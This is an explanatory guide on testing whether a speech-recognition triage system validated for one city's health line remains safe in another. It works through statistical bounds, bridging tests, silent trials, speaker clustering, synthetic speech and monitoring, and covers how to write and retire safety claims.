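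A new population may also bring new kinds of failure. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next case will show a previously unseen kind of failure. Testers can check the bound after every case and stop when it is low enough. In a trial on records of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to get the bound below 10% at 95% confidence. The method can handle a change in the mix of tasks only if the tester knows the ratio of each task's share in the new population to its share in the test, and that ratio has an upper limit. The ratio has no limit for a group missing from the test, so this more advanced method can't account for such a group either.

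The way the operator draws its groups can matter more than any of the formulas. Suppose that of the 60 mixed-language callers, 57 switched between sentences and three switched within them, and that in city B the shares are 10% and 30%. Treated as two groups, the same clean calls now give

0.30 / 3 × 3.0 = 30%

or 19% by the exact calculation. If the operator instead put all callers into a single group, the bound would be 0.1%. The calls are the same in all three cases, and the bound ranges from 0.1% to 19% because each grouping makes a different assumption about which differences between callers affect the software.

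Narrow groups are less likely to hide a conditional shift, but each contains few tests. The formula doesn't determine how narrow the groups should be. The earlier description of the callers can help with that choice, especially the list of speech features that cause errors. The operator should fix the groups before it calculates anything, so that it can't choose the ones that give the answer it wants.

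### Starting from a partial belief

The bound uses only the test results and ignores anything else the operator may know, such as that the same software has worked well in five other cities. Bayesian methods can include such knowledge, but they normally require a complete prior, which states how likely every possible failure rate was before the test. Few people can honestly supply one, and when a test finds no failures, the answer depends heavily on made-up details of the prior.

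Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this target". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the system. That prior typically puts the remaining 10% on a failure rate just above the acceptable limit, because a failure-free test is least able to rule out an unacceptable rate there.

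Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculated how many miles a self-driving car must cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as human drivers. The target in their prior belief is a car 100 times safer than human drivers. The right-hand column applies the same method to an invented case for the health line, where the operator wants to show a miss rate below 1% and has a target of 0.1%.

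| Method | Miles without a death | Emergency calls without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard confidence bound | 275 million | 299 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% sure beforehand that the system meets the target | 69 million | 83 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% sure beforehand | 476 million | 569 |

A conservative method therefore doesn't always require more testing. An assessor with strong prior confidence needs about a quarter of the testing that the standard method requires, and a doubtful one needs nearly twice as much. The calculation uses cautious assumptions wherever the assessor hasn't specified a belief, but it uses the stated 90% as given. If the supplier is 90% sure and city B's health officials are 10% sure, they can at least see that the amounts of testing they need differ by 486 emergency calls.

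Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, extend this to a move between two places. A company has driven its cars in City A without a death and wants to operate in City B. It is 90% sure that the cars meet the design target in each city. If it is also 95% sure that they are no less safe in City B than in City A, miles without a death in City A can reduce the number needed in City B, even to zero. If it is only 80% sure of this, the City A miles don't reduce that number.

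Past a certain point, more clean miles in City A increase the number of clean miles needed in City B. A nearly perfect record in City A is compatible with a prior in which the cars are superb there and just below standard in City B, and the company has said nothing that excludes this. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody would believe this. They answer that the company should then state a further belief that rules it out, and give evidence for that belief.

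The health line would have trouble using this method because it is moving to a harder city. Far more callers in city B mix languages, so the operator has reason to doubt the belief that the line will be no less safe there. That belief would be easier to defend if city A's test had deliberately included a larger share of difficult calls than city B will have, which is one of the situations Salako and colleagues describe.

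Another version of the method starts from some confidence that a system has no dangerous faults. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) show that if an assessor is 90% sure of this, one year without an accident justifies about 94% confidence in five more. They assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, so the result doesn't cover a move to another city. They also doubt that anyone could believe a complex system based on machine learning has no dangerous faults. That belief is more plausible for a simple safeguard, such as a rule that sends every call without a transcript straight to a nurse.

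These methods can still overstate safety if the records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that show when software failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that even a cautious reading of such logs can make the software look safer than a more detailed record would. City A's records should therefore list missed emergencies separately from false alarms.

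Most of these calculations also treat the tests as independent, which is doubtful if, for instance, several calls come from the same speaker. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor keep a small doubt about independence, such as a 5% chance that one success makes the next more likely. As tests without failures accumulate, confidence in the system rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures begins to suggest that the tests were too easy or that nobody was noticing the failures. The Copenhagen software missed more than a third of strokes, so an operator whose software has missed none of 3,000 emergencies should first check how it counted them.

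## Designing the local test

The operator of the health line now knows which of city A's results it can't rely on in city B. It could repeat the whole test there, which would be slow and expensive, or test only what is still in doubt. Drug regulators have long faced the same choice, because companies usually test a medicine on patients in one part of the world and then want to sell it in others.

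### How drug regulators decide

Regulators often used to make companies repeat most of their trials in each new region. To reduce this duplication, the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), a guideline usually called E5. It was issued by ICH, then called the International Conference on Harmonisation, through which they set common rules for medicines.

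Under E5, a regulator first checks whether the foreign evidence is complete. The trials must meet the new region's standards, including its definitions of the disease and its measures of success. If something is missing, the company must supply it before the regulator considers whether the results carry over.

Many AI products would fail at this point. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the American drug regulator. Researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness. The others may have accuracy figures, but they have no evidence of patient benefit that a hospital elsewhere could reuse.

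If the evidence is complete, the regulator considers how sensitive the drug is to differences between populations, including differences in the body, such as age and genes, and in circumstances, such as diet and medical practice. A drug is more likely to act differently in another population if a small change in dose has a large effect or if the body breaks it down by a single route, and less likely to if a wide range of doses works. ICH cautions that no single property predicts sensitivity and that the decision is a matter of judgement.

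The regulator then asks whether a bridging study would settle the remaining doubt. This is a study in the new region that checks whether the foreign results apply there, and its size depends on the doubt:

- If the drug is insensitive and medical practice is similar, the company may not need a bridging study. The same can be true of a sensitive drug if the populations are alike and doctors in the new region know similar drugs well.
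- If the drug is sensitive and the populations differ, but practice is similar and the type of drug is familiar, a study of the drug's immediate effect on the body may be enough.
- If the right dose is in doubt, medical practice differs or the type of drug is new to the region, the company usually has to run a controlled trial on patients.

If patients in the new region respond similarly, the foreign evidence carries over. If they need a different dose for about the same benefit and safety, the evidence can often carry over with the dose changed. If the study fails to confirm the earlier results, the company has to run more trials. A study that confirms the benefit may still be too small to detect side effects. ICH estimates that it takes about 300 patients to assess a serious side effect with a 1% rate, which agrees with the earlier formula for a clean test (3.0 / 300 = 1%).

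### Three levels of testing for AI

Software can be sensitive to a new population for similar reasons. If many emergency calls score just above the alarm threshold, a slight drop in recognition accuracy will push many below it, much as a small change in dose can have a large effect. A chained system also depends on a single route, the transcript. The line would be less sensitive if callers could press a key to reach a nurse, because callers the software failed could still get through.

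| Level | When it is enough | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| No new test | The old test was complete and included enough people from every group, and the software, equipment and staff routine are the same | Reweights the old results and checks that the installation works |
| Bridging test | The old evidence is strong, but a known difference, such as a regional accent, could change the failure rate | Tests a modest number of local speakers and compares the result with the old rate |
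| Full local revalidation | The old test had too few people from an important group, the language or staff routine is new, or a bridging test has failed | Measures the failure rate locally without relying on the old one |

One project can use all three levels. In city B, the recogniser's three-minute limit needs no new test. Callers who speak one language have a slightly different accent from those in city A, so a bridging test should be enough for them. Mixed-language callers need full local revalidation because city A tested only 60 of their calls. The nurses' ability to catch mistakes also needs full local revalidation.

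Pharmacologists often know how the body breaks down a drug, so they can say which differences between people are likely to matter, but nobody can yet predict in the same way which voices a speech recogniser will fail on. A bridging test for the health line should therefore count missed emergencies rather than rely on a quicker stand-in such as word error rate.

### Whether every site should run its own test

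In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) would not allow the lowest level. They want every hospital to test a model before using it and to repeat the test regularly. ICH, in contrast, hoped that regulators would need fewer bridging studies as they gained experience.

Youssef and colleagues argue that researchers often choose outside test data because it is available, even if the patients are unlike those the model will be used on. Many models also rely on information about how a hospital works. Youssef and colleagues would want an explanation if a model that predicts readmission worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

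Their article is a two-page opinion piece, with no data on whether hospitals that retest everything harm fewer patients. But the earlier evidence on alarm thresholds and staff routines supports their position, so skipping a new test is hard to defend for any result that depends on those thresholds or routines. They also note that even a little local data, collected over a short period, can be valuable, so a local test can be small.

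In Toronto, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues built a program that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery (*The silent trial*, 2022). Its c-statistic was 0.90 on images held back from the original collection. When they ran it on new patients for about five months, without showing its predictions to the clinicians, the c-statistic fell to 0.50, no better than guessing.

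The program was marking every kidney as obstructed, so it caught 100% of the true cases and would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only missed cases. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the c-statistic rose to about 0.85.

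In a silent trial like this one, software runs where people will use it, but staff don't see its output. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduce the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group developing guidance for such trials. They argue that hospitals can also use these trials to choose alarm thresholds, check fairness locally and involve patients. In the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard", based on experience at a Toronto children's hospital.

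McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 studies published since 2015. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the software's output against what was actually wrong with the patients.

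Randomised trials are expensive, and *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials partly as a way to learn more before paying for one. A silent trial uses calls that people are making anyway, so most of the cost is in finding out which calls were emergencies. The health line already collects much of that information because a nurse rings every caller back.

Local testing is harder for small sites. A clinic with 30 emergency calls a year can't measure a 5% miss rate precisely, but it could still detect a gross failure. If the software misses one emergency in ten, there is a 96% chance of at least one miss in 30 calls. A fault like the one in Toronto would probably be obvious within days. Clinics with similar callers could also pool their results, as long as each one checks its own phones and staff routine.

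Local testing can duplicate earlier work, and E5 exists because repeating clinical trials delays treatment and wastes money. Sites can avoid some of this duplication by sharing descriptions of emergencies, scoring rules and spelling lists. A silent trial also need not delay the opening of a service if staff can do the sorting themselves in the meantime. If City B has too few nurses for that, a long test would also harm callers by leaving them with no line to ring, and the operator might reasonably run a smaller test and watch the first months of service closely.

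### Recruiting speakers

To bring the bound for city B back down to 0.1%, the operator would need 1,140 further mixed-language emergency calls without a miss. It can recruit people to act out emergencies over the phone rather than wait for that many real ones.

The speakers should match the operator's description of city B's callers. The operator can set quotas for age, district, type of phone and pattern of language switching, and recruit through clinics and community groups. A notice at a university would attract mostly young people, who may switch languages differently from older people. The operator should also record who refuses to take part, because they may speak differently from those who agree. CANAIRI works with an Aboriginal health unit in Adelaide so that the people most affected can guide its work. City B's operator could similarly ask local residents to help write the emergency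 scenarios.

Each speaker should describe a picture of the emergency in their own words rather than read from a script, since recognisers usually do better on read speech. Even a written summary would suggest words and a language to use. The operator should also include non-emergencies, to measure false alarms.

Acted calls will still sound calmer than real ones, so they can't replace a silent trial. But they let the operator find serious faults before any real caller depends on the software.

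### Consent

The operator should ask for separate permissions to record the speaker for this test, keep the recording for later tests, publish it, let the supplier train on it, and clone the voice. Half of the RedVox contributors refused publication, so an operator that required every permission could lose many speakers.

If the supplier trains on some of the recordings, the operator can't use the same speakers to test the result. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) recommends that no speaker appear in both the training data and the test data, because a model can learn one person's habits and then do worse on speakers it wasn't trained on.

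A real caller with chest pain can't study a consent form, so the operator could ask an ethics committee to approve the silent trial and have the nurse explain it during the call back. The nurse should explain clearly, in the caller's own language, what the software does. Kwong and colleagues surveyed families and found that patients lacked information about how the program would be used in their care.

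### Real and synthetic voices

A text-to-speech program could produce 1,140 calls in an afternoon. The operator would also not have to collect and keep sensitive recordings, an advantage noted in *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026).

In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence synthetic speech provides. They took 507 recordings of volunteers reading Turkish sentences, generated synthetic versions of the same sentences and ran both through a range of speech recognisers. The table shows how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate the word error rate (WER) on real speech as well as the synthetic recordings do.

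| Test material | Worth, with 6 recognisers | Worth, with 19 recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made voice (XTTS) | 9 | 10 |
| Clone of each speaker (VoxCPM2) | 3 | 4 |
| Clone of each speaker (Chatterbox), with the background noise and sound quality of the real recording | 122 | 70 |
| The 507 real recordings | 251 | 309 |

The real recordings are worth fewer than 507 randomly chosen ones because the researchers could use only speakers for whom they found a second recording. The ready-made voice was easier to recognise than the real speech, with a WER 5.7 points lower. VoxCPM2's clones were the best guide to which sentences were hard, but their WER was about 10 points too low. A synthetic voice can therefore closely resemble the speaker and still make recognition seem more accurate than it is on real speech.

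Errors on synthetic speech can also be false alarms. In 24% of cases, a recogniser made an error on the ready-made voice but not on the real recording of the same sentence. The best figure in the table, 122, is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 239. Producing those clones required a real recording of each speaker, so the operator would still have to recruit people.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) suggests that synthetic speech lacks some features of real recordings. Three listeners tried to pick the real recording from pairs of real and cloned speech. All three noticed background sounds and changes of pace that occurred only in the real recordings. Two also noticed breathing and microphone noise, and two found the clones emotionally flatter. Frightened callers probably differ from calm ones in these same respects.

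Checking that synthetic speech is clear doesn't show whether it resembles the speech of real users. For *S³-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants on scientific questions, four annotators judged 98 to 100% of the sampled synthetic speech to be accurately pronounced. That check is useful for technical terms, but a person describing a collapse may mispronounce words.

Synthetic speech is still useful for narrowing the choice of product. Six recognisers ranked in the same order on the Chatterbox voices as on the real recordings. The operator could also use synthetic speech to check hundreds of street names, but should not count synthetic calls towards the 1,140.

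### Phones, transcripts and silent running

Speakers should call the actual line on their own phones, from the places they normally call from. If the operator uploads clean recordings instead, it will miss faults in the path between the phone and the software. The Toronto program failed because of a file format, and a change in how a phone company compresses sound could cause a similar failure.

If the operator also wants transcripts, the transcribers should speak both of the callers' languages and agree on spelling rules before they see the recogniser's output. The rules should specify which alphabet to use for borrowed words, how to write numbers and which dialect spellings to accept. Two people should transcribe some of the calls independently. If they disagree on 6% of the words, a two-point difference between two recognisers may mean very little.

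After the acted calls, the operator can open the line with nurses listening to every message and deciding whom to ring first. The software flags calls in the background, but the nurses don't see the flags, because a flag could influence their judgement of whether a call was an emergency and make the software appear more accurate than it is. A clinician who speaks both languages should check a sample of the nurses' judgements.

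If the operator uses the first weeks to set the alarm threshold or fix a fault, it needs new callers for the final test. Kwong and colleagues used their first silent trial to repair the program and then tested it on a second group of patients, where the program had a c-statistic of about 0.91. A silent trial can't show how nurses respond to the flags, so the operator should also have them work with visible flags for a supervised period before relying on the software.

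### Fixing the pass mark

The operator should write down the pass mark before seeing any results, so that it can't choose one that the software happens to meet. Tuncer and colleagues set their own thresholds in advance. The plan should also name the groups, the number of speakers in each, what counts as a miss and when the test ends. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends ending with an explicit decision to expand, revise or stop. The supplier must not update the software during the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise advises researchers to pin the model version.

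A bridging test compares the new result with the old one, so it also needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest increase in the failure rate that the operator will accept. The software passes only if the test rules out a larger increase.

City A's software missed 3.0% of emergencies among callers who speak one language. Suppose the operator sets a margin of 2 percentage points for the same group in city B. The table shows three possible results, with each call coming from a different person. The second-to-last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the cities.

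| Missed in city B | Measured increase (points) | Largest increase not ruled out (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 100 | 0.0 | 5.5 | Not shown |
| 18 of 600 | 0.0 | 1.8 | Pass |
| 24 of 600 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Not shown |

None of these results differs significantly from city A's. An operator that looked only for a significant difference would accept all three, and the smallest test would be the easiest to pass. With a margin, a result can't pass just because the test was too small to detect a problem.

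Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be. If city B has 1,000 mixed-language emergencies a year, a margin of 2 points means accepting up to 20 more missed emergencies, and the people who might make those calls should have a say in that. The operator also needs a fixed upper limit on the miss rate. Otherwise, each new city could be 2 points worse than the last and still pass. A margin is also of little use if the old result was bad. City A's software missed 11.7% of mixed-language emergencies, so doing no worse in city B would hardly make the software safe there.

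### Why speakers count for more than recordings

Suppose the operator collects its 1,140 mixed-language calls from 57 speakers, 20 from each. If the software has trouble with one person's vowels, it will probably have trouble in many of that person's calls. A speaker's twentieth call therefore adds less information than a call from someone new.

Statisticians measure this with the within-speaker correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between speakers. It is 0 if one person's calls are no more alike than anyone else's, and 1 if each person's calls all succeed or all fail. The design effect shows how much this reduces the value of the test:

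design effect = 1 + (calls per speaker − 1) × within-speaker correlation

With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 1,140 calls give about as much information as 1,140 / 2.9 = 393 independent calls. The table shows the equivalent number of independent calls if the same 1,140 calls came from other numbers of speakers.

| Speakers | Calls each | Design effect | Worth in independent calls |
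|---|---|---|---|
| 1,140 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,140 |
| 228 | 5 | 1.4 | 814 |
| 57 | 20 | 2.9 | 393 |
| 19 | 60 | 6.9 | 165 |

Asking the same 57 people for more calls soon stops helping, because their calls can never provide more information than 57 / 0.1 = 570 independent ones. To get the equivalent of 1,140 independent calls at 20 calls each, the operator would need 166 speakers.

If the software misses none of the 1,140 calls, the bound for city B is therefore about 0.26% instead of the 0.1% calculated earlier. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into such a formula gives only an approximation. A more exact model, in which each speaker has their own miss rate, gives about 0.18%. Both figures are far below the claim's limit of 5%, so 57 speakers may well be enough for this operator.

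The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. Anglin uses about that value as a moderate case in simulations, but the correlation can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 among 20 answers to the same prompt. If calls from the same health line speaker were that strongly correlated, the 1,140 calls would provide only as much information as 193 independent calls. The operator should estimate the correlation from a pilot with a few calls from each speaker.

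With few speakers, the operator also can't be sure how much people vary. Anglin corrects for this by reducing the number again. The correction is slight for 57 speakers, from 393 to about 376, but would halve the number for five.

Emergencies can cluster as well. If all 57 speakers act out the same 20 scenes, the test covers only 20 emergencies, and any easy scene appears 57 times. Kaur describes the same problem in safety tests whose prompts come from a few templates. The operator should write many more scenes than any one speaker will act out.

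Resampling whole speakers is a simple way to get a reliable confidence interval. A program draws 57 speakers at random from the 57, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the miss rate from all their calls, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, compared this method with resampling individual recordings. On real data, resampling whole blocks gave intervals about 1.5 times as wide for a set of conversations and twice as wide for a set of meetings. In a simulation with 30 recordings in each block and a correlation of 0.1, the 95% interval contained the true value 95% of the time with whole blocks, but only 69% of the time with individual recordings.

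Resampling can't help if the software missed nothing, because every sample would then give a miss rate of zero. In that case the operator has to use the bound.

### Comparing groups of callers

The operator will also want to know whether the software works worse for one group than another. Comparing the two averages can mislead, because a few unusual speakers can create a gap. A mixed-effects model separates differences between groups from differences between individual speakers. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, use this form for word errors:

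log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other conditions

The group effect is the difference the operator wants to estimate. The speaker effect is positive for people whose speech is harder for the software than that of others in their group. The model treats the speakers as a random sample because the operator is interested in all of city B's callers, not only the 57 it recruited. Other conditions might include age or background noise. For missed emergencies, the operator would use a version of the model that predicts the odds of a miss in each call.

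Liu and colleagues simulated two groups of 100 speakers each, with identical true error rates but large differences between individual speakers. A standard comparison that ignored these differences falsely showed a significant gap between the groups in 42.6% of the simulations. The mixed-effects model did so in 5.2%, close to the 5% that a correct method should give.

They found the same problem in LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of recordings of people reading books aloud. The standard comparison showed a significantly lower WER for men than for women in one part of the test set, which had 40 speakers, and a significantly higher WER for men in the other, which had 33. The mixed-effects model showed no significant difference in either part. With so few speakers, though, the model could have missed a substantial gap, so this doesn't prove that the recogniser worked equally well for men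 and women.

*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes similar statistical models for testing language models. It distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Buyers usually need the second, which is less certain. NIST also notes that these statistical models rely on more assumptions than a simple average does, although analysts can check some of them.

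If every mixed-language speaker calls from a street and everyone else from a quiet room, no model can separate the effect of language from that of noise. The operator should have each speaker make half of their calls from each place, so that it can compare the same voices in both conditions and differences between speakers affect the result much less. The model also needs a reasonable number of misses. If the software misses only two emergencies in a group, the operator should report the count and the bound, and use the share of critical phrases preserved to look for smaller differences.

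### Common mistakes and their signs

Many mistakes in a local test leave traces that the operator can look for before it trusts the result.

| Mistake | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The speakers are too alike | Their ages, districts or switching patterns cover a narrower range than the description of the callers |
| One speaker dominates the result | Leaving out that person changes the miss rate a lot |
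| The analysis treats calls as independent | The confidence interval widens sharply when the operator resamples whole speakers |
| The same people appear in training and testing | The miss rate jumps when new speakers ring |
| Speakers read from a script | There are few pauses or restarts, and WER is much higher in the silent trial |
| The sound reaches the software in the wrong format | Errors rise for every group at once, or the software flags everyone or no one |
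| Transcribers use different spellings | WER varies with the transcriber more than with the speaker |
| The supplier updates the software during the test | The miss rate or the scores shift abruptly on one date |
| The operator leaves out abandoned calls | The phone system's log lists more calls than the results do |
| Nurses see the flags | They agree with the software more often than a clinician who hasn't seen them |

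## Writing the claim and deciding when it lapses

If the tests in city B go well, the operator then has to tell health officials, nurses and callers how safe the software is there. The claim should state only what the tests support and name the events after which people should stop relying on it.

### A weak claim and a strong one

A supplier's brochure might contain this sentence:

> Our clinically tested software supports several languages and is safe for callers in city B.

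No test result could contradict it. "Clinically tested" doesn't identify the people tested, "supports" may mean only that the software accepts the language, and "safe" has no rate attached. A stronger version, with invented results, might read:

> Version 4.2 of the software, transcribing live with an alarm threshold of 31, misses fewer than 5% of emergency calls to city B's health line and flags at most 10% of other calls. An emergency call counts as missed if the caller hangs up before the software flags it. The claim covers adults who ring on their own phones and speak the main language, or mix it with the second language. It assumes a nurse rings every caller back. It lapses on 1 December 2027, or earlier if one of the listed events occurs.

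The evidence for each group belongs beside it:

| Callers | Evidence | Emergencies missed | Highest miss rate not ruled out (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 600 acted calls, each from a different person | 18 (3.0%) | 4.4% |
| Mixed languages | 160 real emergencies in the silent trial, each from a different caller | 3 (1.9%) | 4.8% |
| Third language only | None | Unknown | 100% |
| Children | None | Unknown | 100% |

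The two bounds are separate, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong could be nearly 10%. The last two groups get 100% because nobody has tested them. If the operator left those cells blank, readers might assume the average applied.

People the claim doesn't cover will still call the line. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a restriction that appears only in technical documents may have little effect on what staff do. The operator could let callers press a key for the third language and send those calls straight to a nurse.

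The claim also covers only the nurses' use of the software to decide which callers to ring first. It doesn't support a later decision to save money by no longer ringing unflagged callers, because a caller whose emergency the software missed would then get no call instead of a late one.

### Recording the assumption that old evidence applies

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and records the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. City B's case relies on one such assumption to use city A's results: "The miss rate for callers who speak one language is at most 2 percentage points higher in city B than in city A." Next to it, the operator can record the bridging test that supports it, the changes that could make it false (such as a new phone network), and the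 person who watches for those changes. Without this entry, a reader could mistake the 3,000 emergency calls tested in city A for direct evidence about city B.

Mukundan and colleagues propose a document of this kind, called a Validity Case. They designed it for decisions about individual people, such as whom to hire, and built it around seven questions. The right-hand column gives possible answers for the health line.

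| Question | Answer for the health line |
|---|---|
| What claim supports the decision? | A call that the software doesn't flag can wait |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | Clinicians who speak both languages judged which calls were emergencies |
| What could undermine it? | Some emergencies may never have come to anyone's notice |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | The bridging test and the silent trial took place in city B |
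| What reliance is justified? | Choosing the order of the calls back |
| Who must answer a challenge? | A named manager at the operator and a contact at the supplier |
| When must reliance change? | After any event on the operator's list |

The first answer is the most useful. The supplier claims only that the software flags most emergencies, but nurses also act on the assumption that an unflagged caller can wait, so the tests need to support that assumption.

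An assessor can then reach one of four findings. If the claim has no clear meaning, the institution must reword or withdraw it. If the claim is clear but the evidence is too thin, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or hold off. If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use can go ahead. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the use and reconsider past decisions. After this last finding, the health line might have to review weeks of unflagged calls to find people who still need help.

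Nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases lead to better decisions. Mukundan and colleagues call for a study of whether they do, and warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.

### What suppliers' published results leave out

The safety case will probably also cite the supplier's results, which may lack details it needs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that puts about 100,000 test results for 5,816 AI models into a common format. Each card indicates whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the result and whether results from different sources are comparable. The tool also traces a score to the part of the test it came from, which a speech test could use to separate results by accent.

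At least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing for 96.5% of the results. The settings were mainly ones that matter for language models, such as the maximum length of an answer. For a speech recogniser, the operator would also need to know the language setting and whether the test ran live. For 98.2% of the model-test pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. These differences could come from chance or from different settings, but they are a reason not to rely on a single reported score.

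Reuel and colleagues also found that the typical test had only three of 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). This figure probably makes reporting look worse than it is, because much of the documentation comes from a separate collection of descriptions that covered only 211 of the 635 tests. A field could be empty because that collection didn't include the test. The cards, which don't assign grades, are most useful to the operator as a list of questions for the supplier, and as a format for publishing city B's results so that a third city can reuse them.

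### Events that end the claim

The operator should list these events before the line opens, when nobody yet has a reason to play one down.

| Event | What lapses | What the operator can keep |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the software, or someone changes a setting | All miss rates and the alarm threshold | The test recordings, scoring rules and description of the callers |
| A new group starts to use the line, or a small one grows | The overall miss rate | The miss rates for the other groups |
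| The phone network or equipment changes | The miss rates of everyone who uses it | Results for callers whose equipment stays the same |
| Nurses stop ringing unflagged callers, or take much longer to do so | Any claim about harm to callers | The software's miss rates |
| A monitored rate crosses its limit | The whole claim, until the operator finds the cause | Evidence that the cause doesn't affect |
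| The expiry date passes | The whole claim | Whatever a new local test confirms |

An update ends the claim even if the supplier calls it an improvement, since newer recognisers sometimes do worse on some accents. Suppliers that run the software on their own computers can change it without the operator noticing, so the contract should require notice of updates. The operator can also replay the same 200 recordings every night, because if many of the transcripts change, something in the system has changed.

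### When the supplier retrains the software

A supplier may offer to retrain the recogniser on speech from city B. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2023) proposes a way to do this without rebuilding the whole safety case.

The process has three stages. In the first, the developers write a safety case for the original component and design monitors for the assumptions that could become false. One example is a speech recogniser trained on adult voices. Its safety case records that fact, so the system needs a monitor that detects when the speaker isn't an adult.

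The second stage begins when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to change the model. People who understand the safety case then work out which parts of it the alarm or change affects. They may not need to retrain the model. On the health line, for instance, the operator could instead send children's calls straight to a nurse.

In the third stage, the developers retrain the component, repeat only the affected parts of the assessment and update the monitors.

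The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep some layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the rest. Picardi and colleagues suggest that evidence about the old data and the fixed layers may not need to be repeated. This is convincing for records of how people collected and labelled the old data, but much less so for miss rates, because the fixed layers feed into the retrained ones and the result can change for any caller. Gündüz's Turkish recogniser, for example, improved on media speech after further training but got worse on noisy recordings.

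The York researchers acknowledge that even small changes in the data can have unpredictable effects, and that they don't yet have a strategy for assuring only part of a model trained in steps. After any retraining, the operator should therefore run the new version on the stored recordings from every group. This takes little work once the recordings exist, but the test is valid only if the supplier hasn't trained on them.

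### Monitoring when nobody knows the true words

Once the line is open, nobody writes down exactly what each caller said, so the operator can't calculate a word error rate (WER) for every call. Picardi and colleagues describe indirect signs that developers can use instead. Developers can compare two sensors that should agree, or check an output against known facts. For example, a car that detects a 30 mph sign on a British motorway has probably misread it. They can also count events that tend to come before accidents, such as a self-driving car handing control back to its driver.

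The health line could use all three. It could run a second recogniser and count disagreements, look for street names that don't exist in city B, and count how often the software asks callers to repeat themselves. A sudden rise would show that something had changed. A low count of disagreements is less reassuring, since both recognisers may make the same mistake on an accent that neither learned well.

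People can also transcribe a random sample of calls each month, which gives a true WER and shows which phrases the recogniser loses. The transcribers should decide for themselves whether a caller mixed languages. If the recogniser drops the second language, its transcript will show only one, and the failures will be counted in the wrong group.

Such a sample is a poor way to find missed emergencies. Suppose the line receives 10,000 calls a month and 9,000 go unflagged, including 5 emergencies. Someone who checks 200 unflagged calls a month will find one missed emergency about every nine months. The nurses' callbacks are a much better source, because the nurses speak to nearly everyone.

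Other signs take almost no effort to collect, but each misses some failures. Requests to repeat don't reveal when the recogniser writes down a wrong word with high confidence. Nurses can correct a transcript when they ring back, but a nurse who speaks only one of the languages will miss errors in the other. A low number of corrections for mixed-language callers may therefore reflect the nurses' language skills more than the software's accuracy. Complaints can prove that failures happened but not how often they happen, and a complaints form in only the main language will miss many of the people the software serves worst.

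The operator also has to decide how many misses are too many. If mixed-language callers make 40 emergency calls a month, or 120 in three months, the operator could check more calls after four misses in three months. After seven, it could suspend the claim and have nurses sort every call again. The table shows how often misses would reach each limit, assuming that the calls are independent and that someone finds every miss.

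| True miss rate | Four or more misses | Seven or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 1% |
| 5% | 86% | 39% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 96% |

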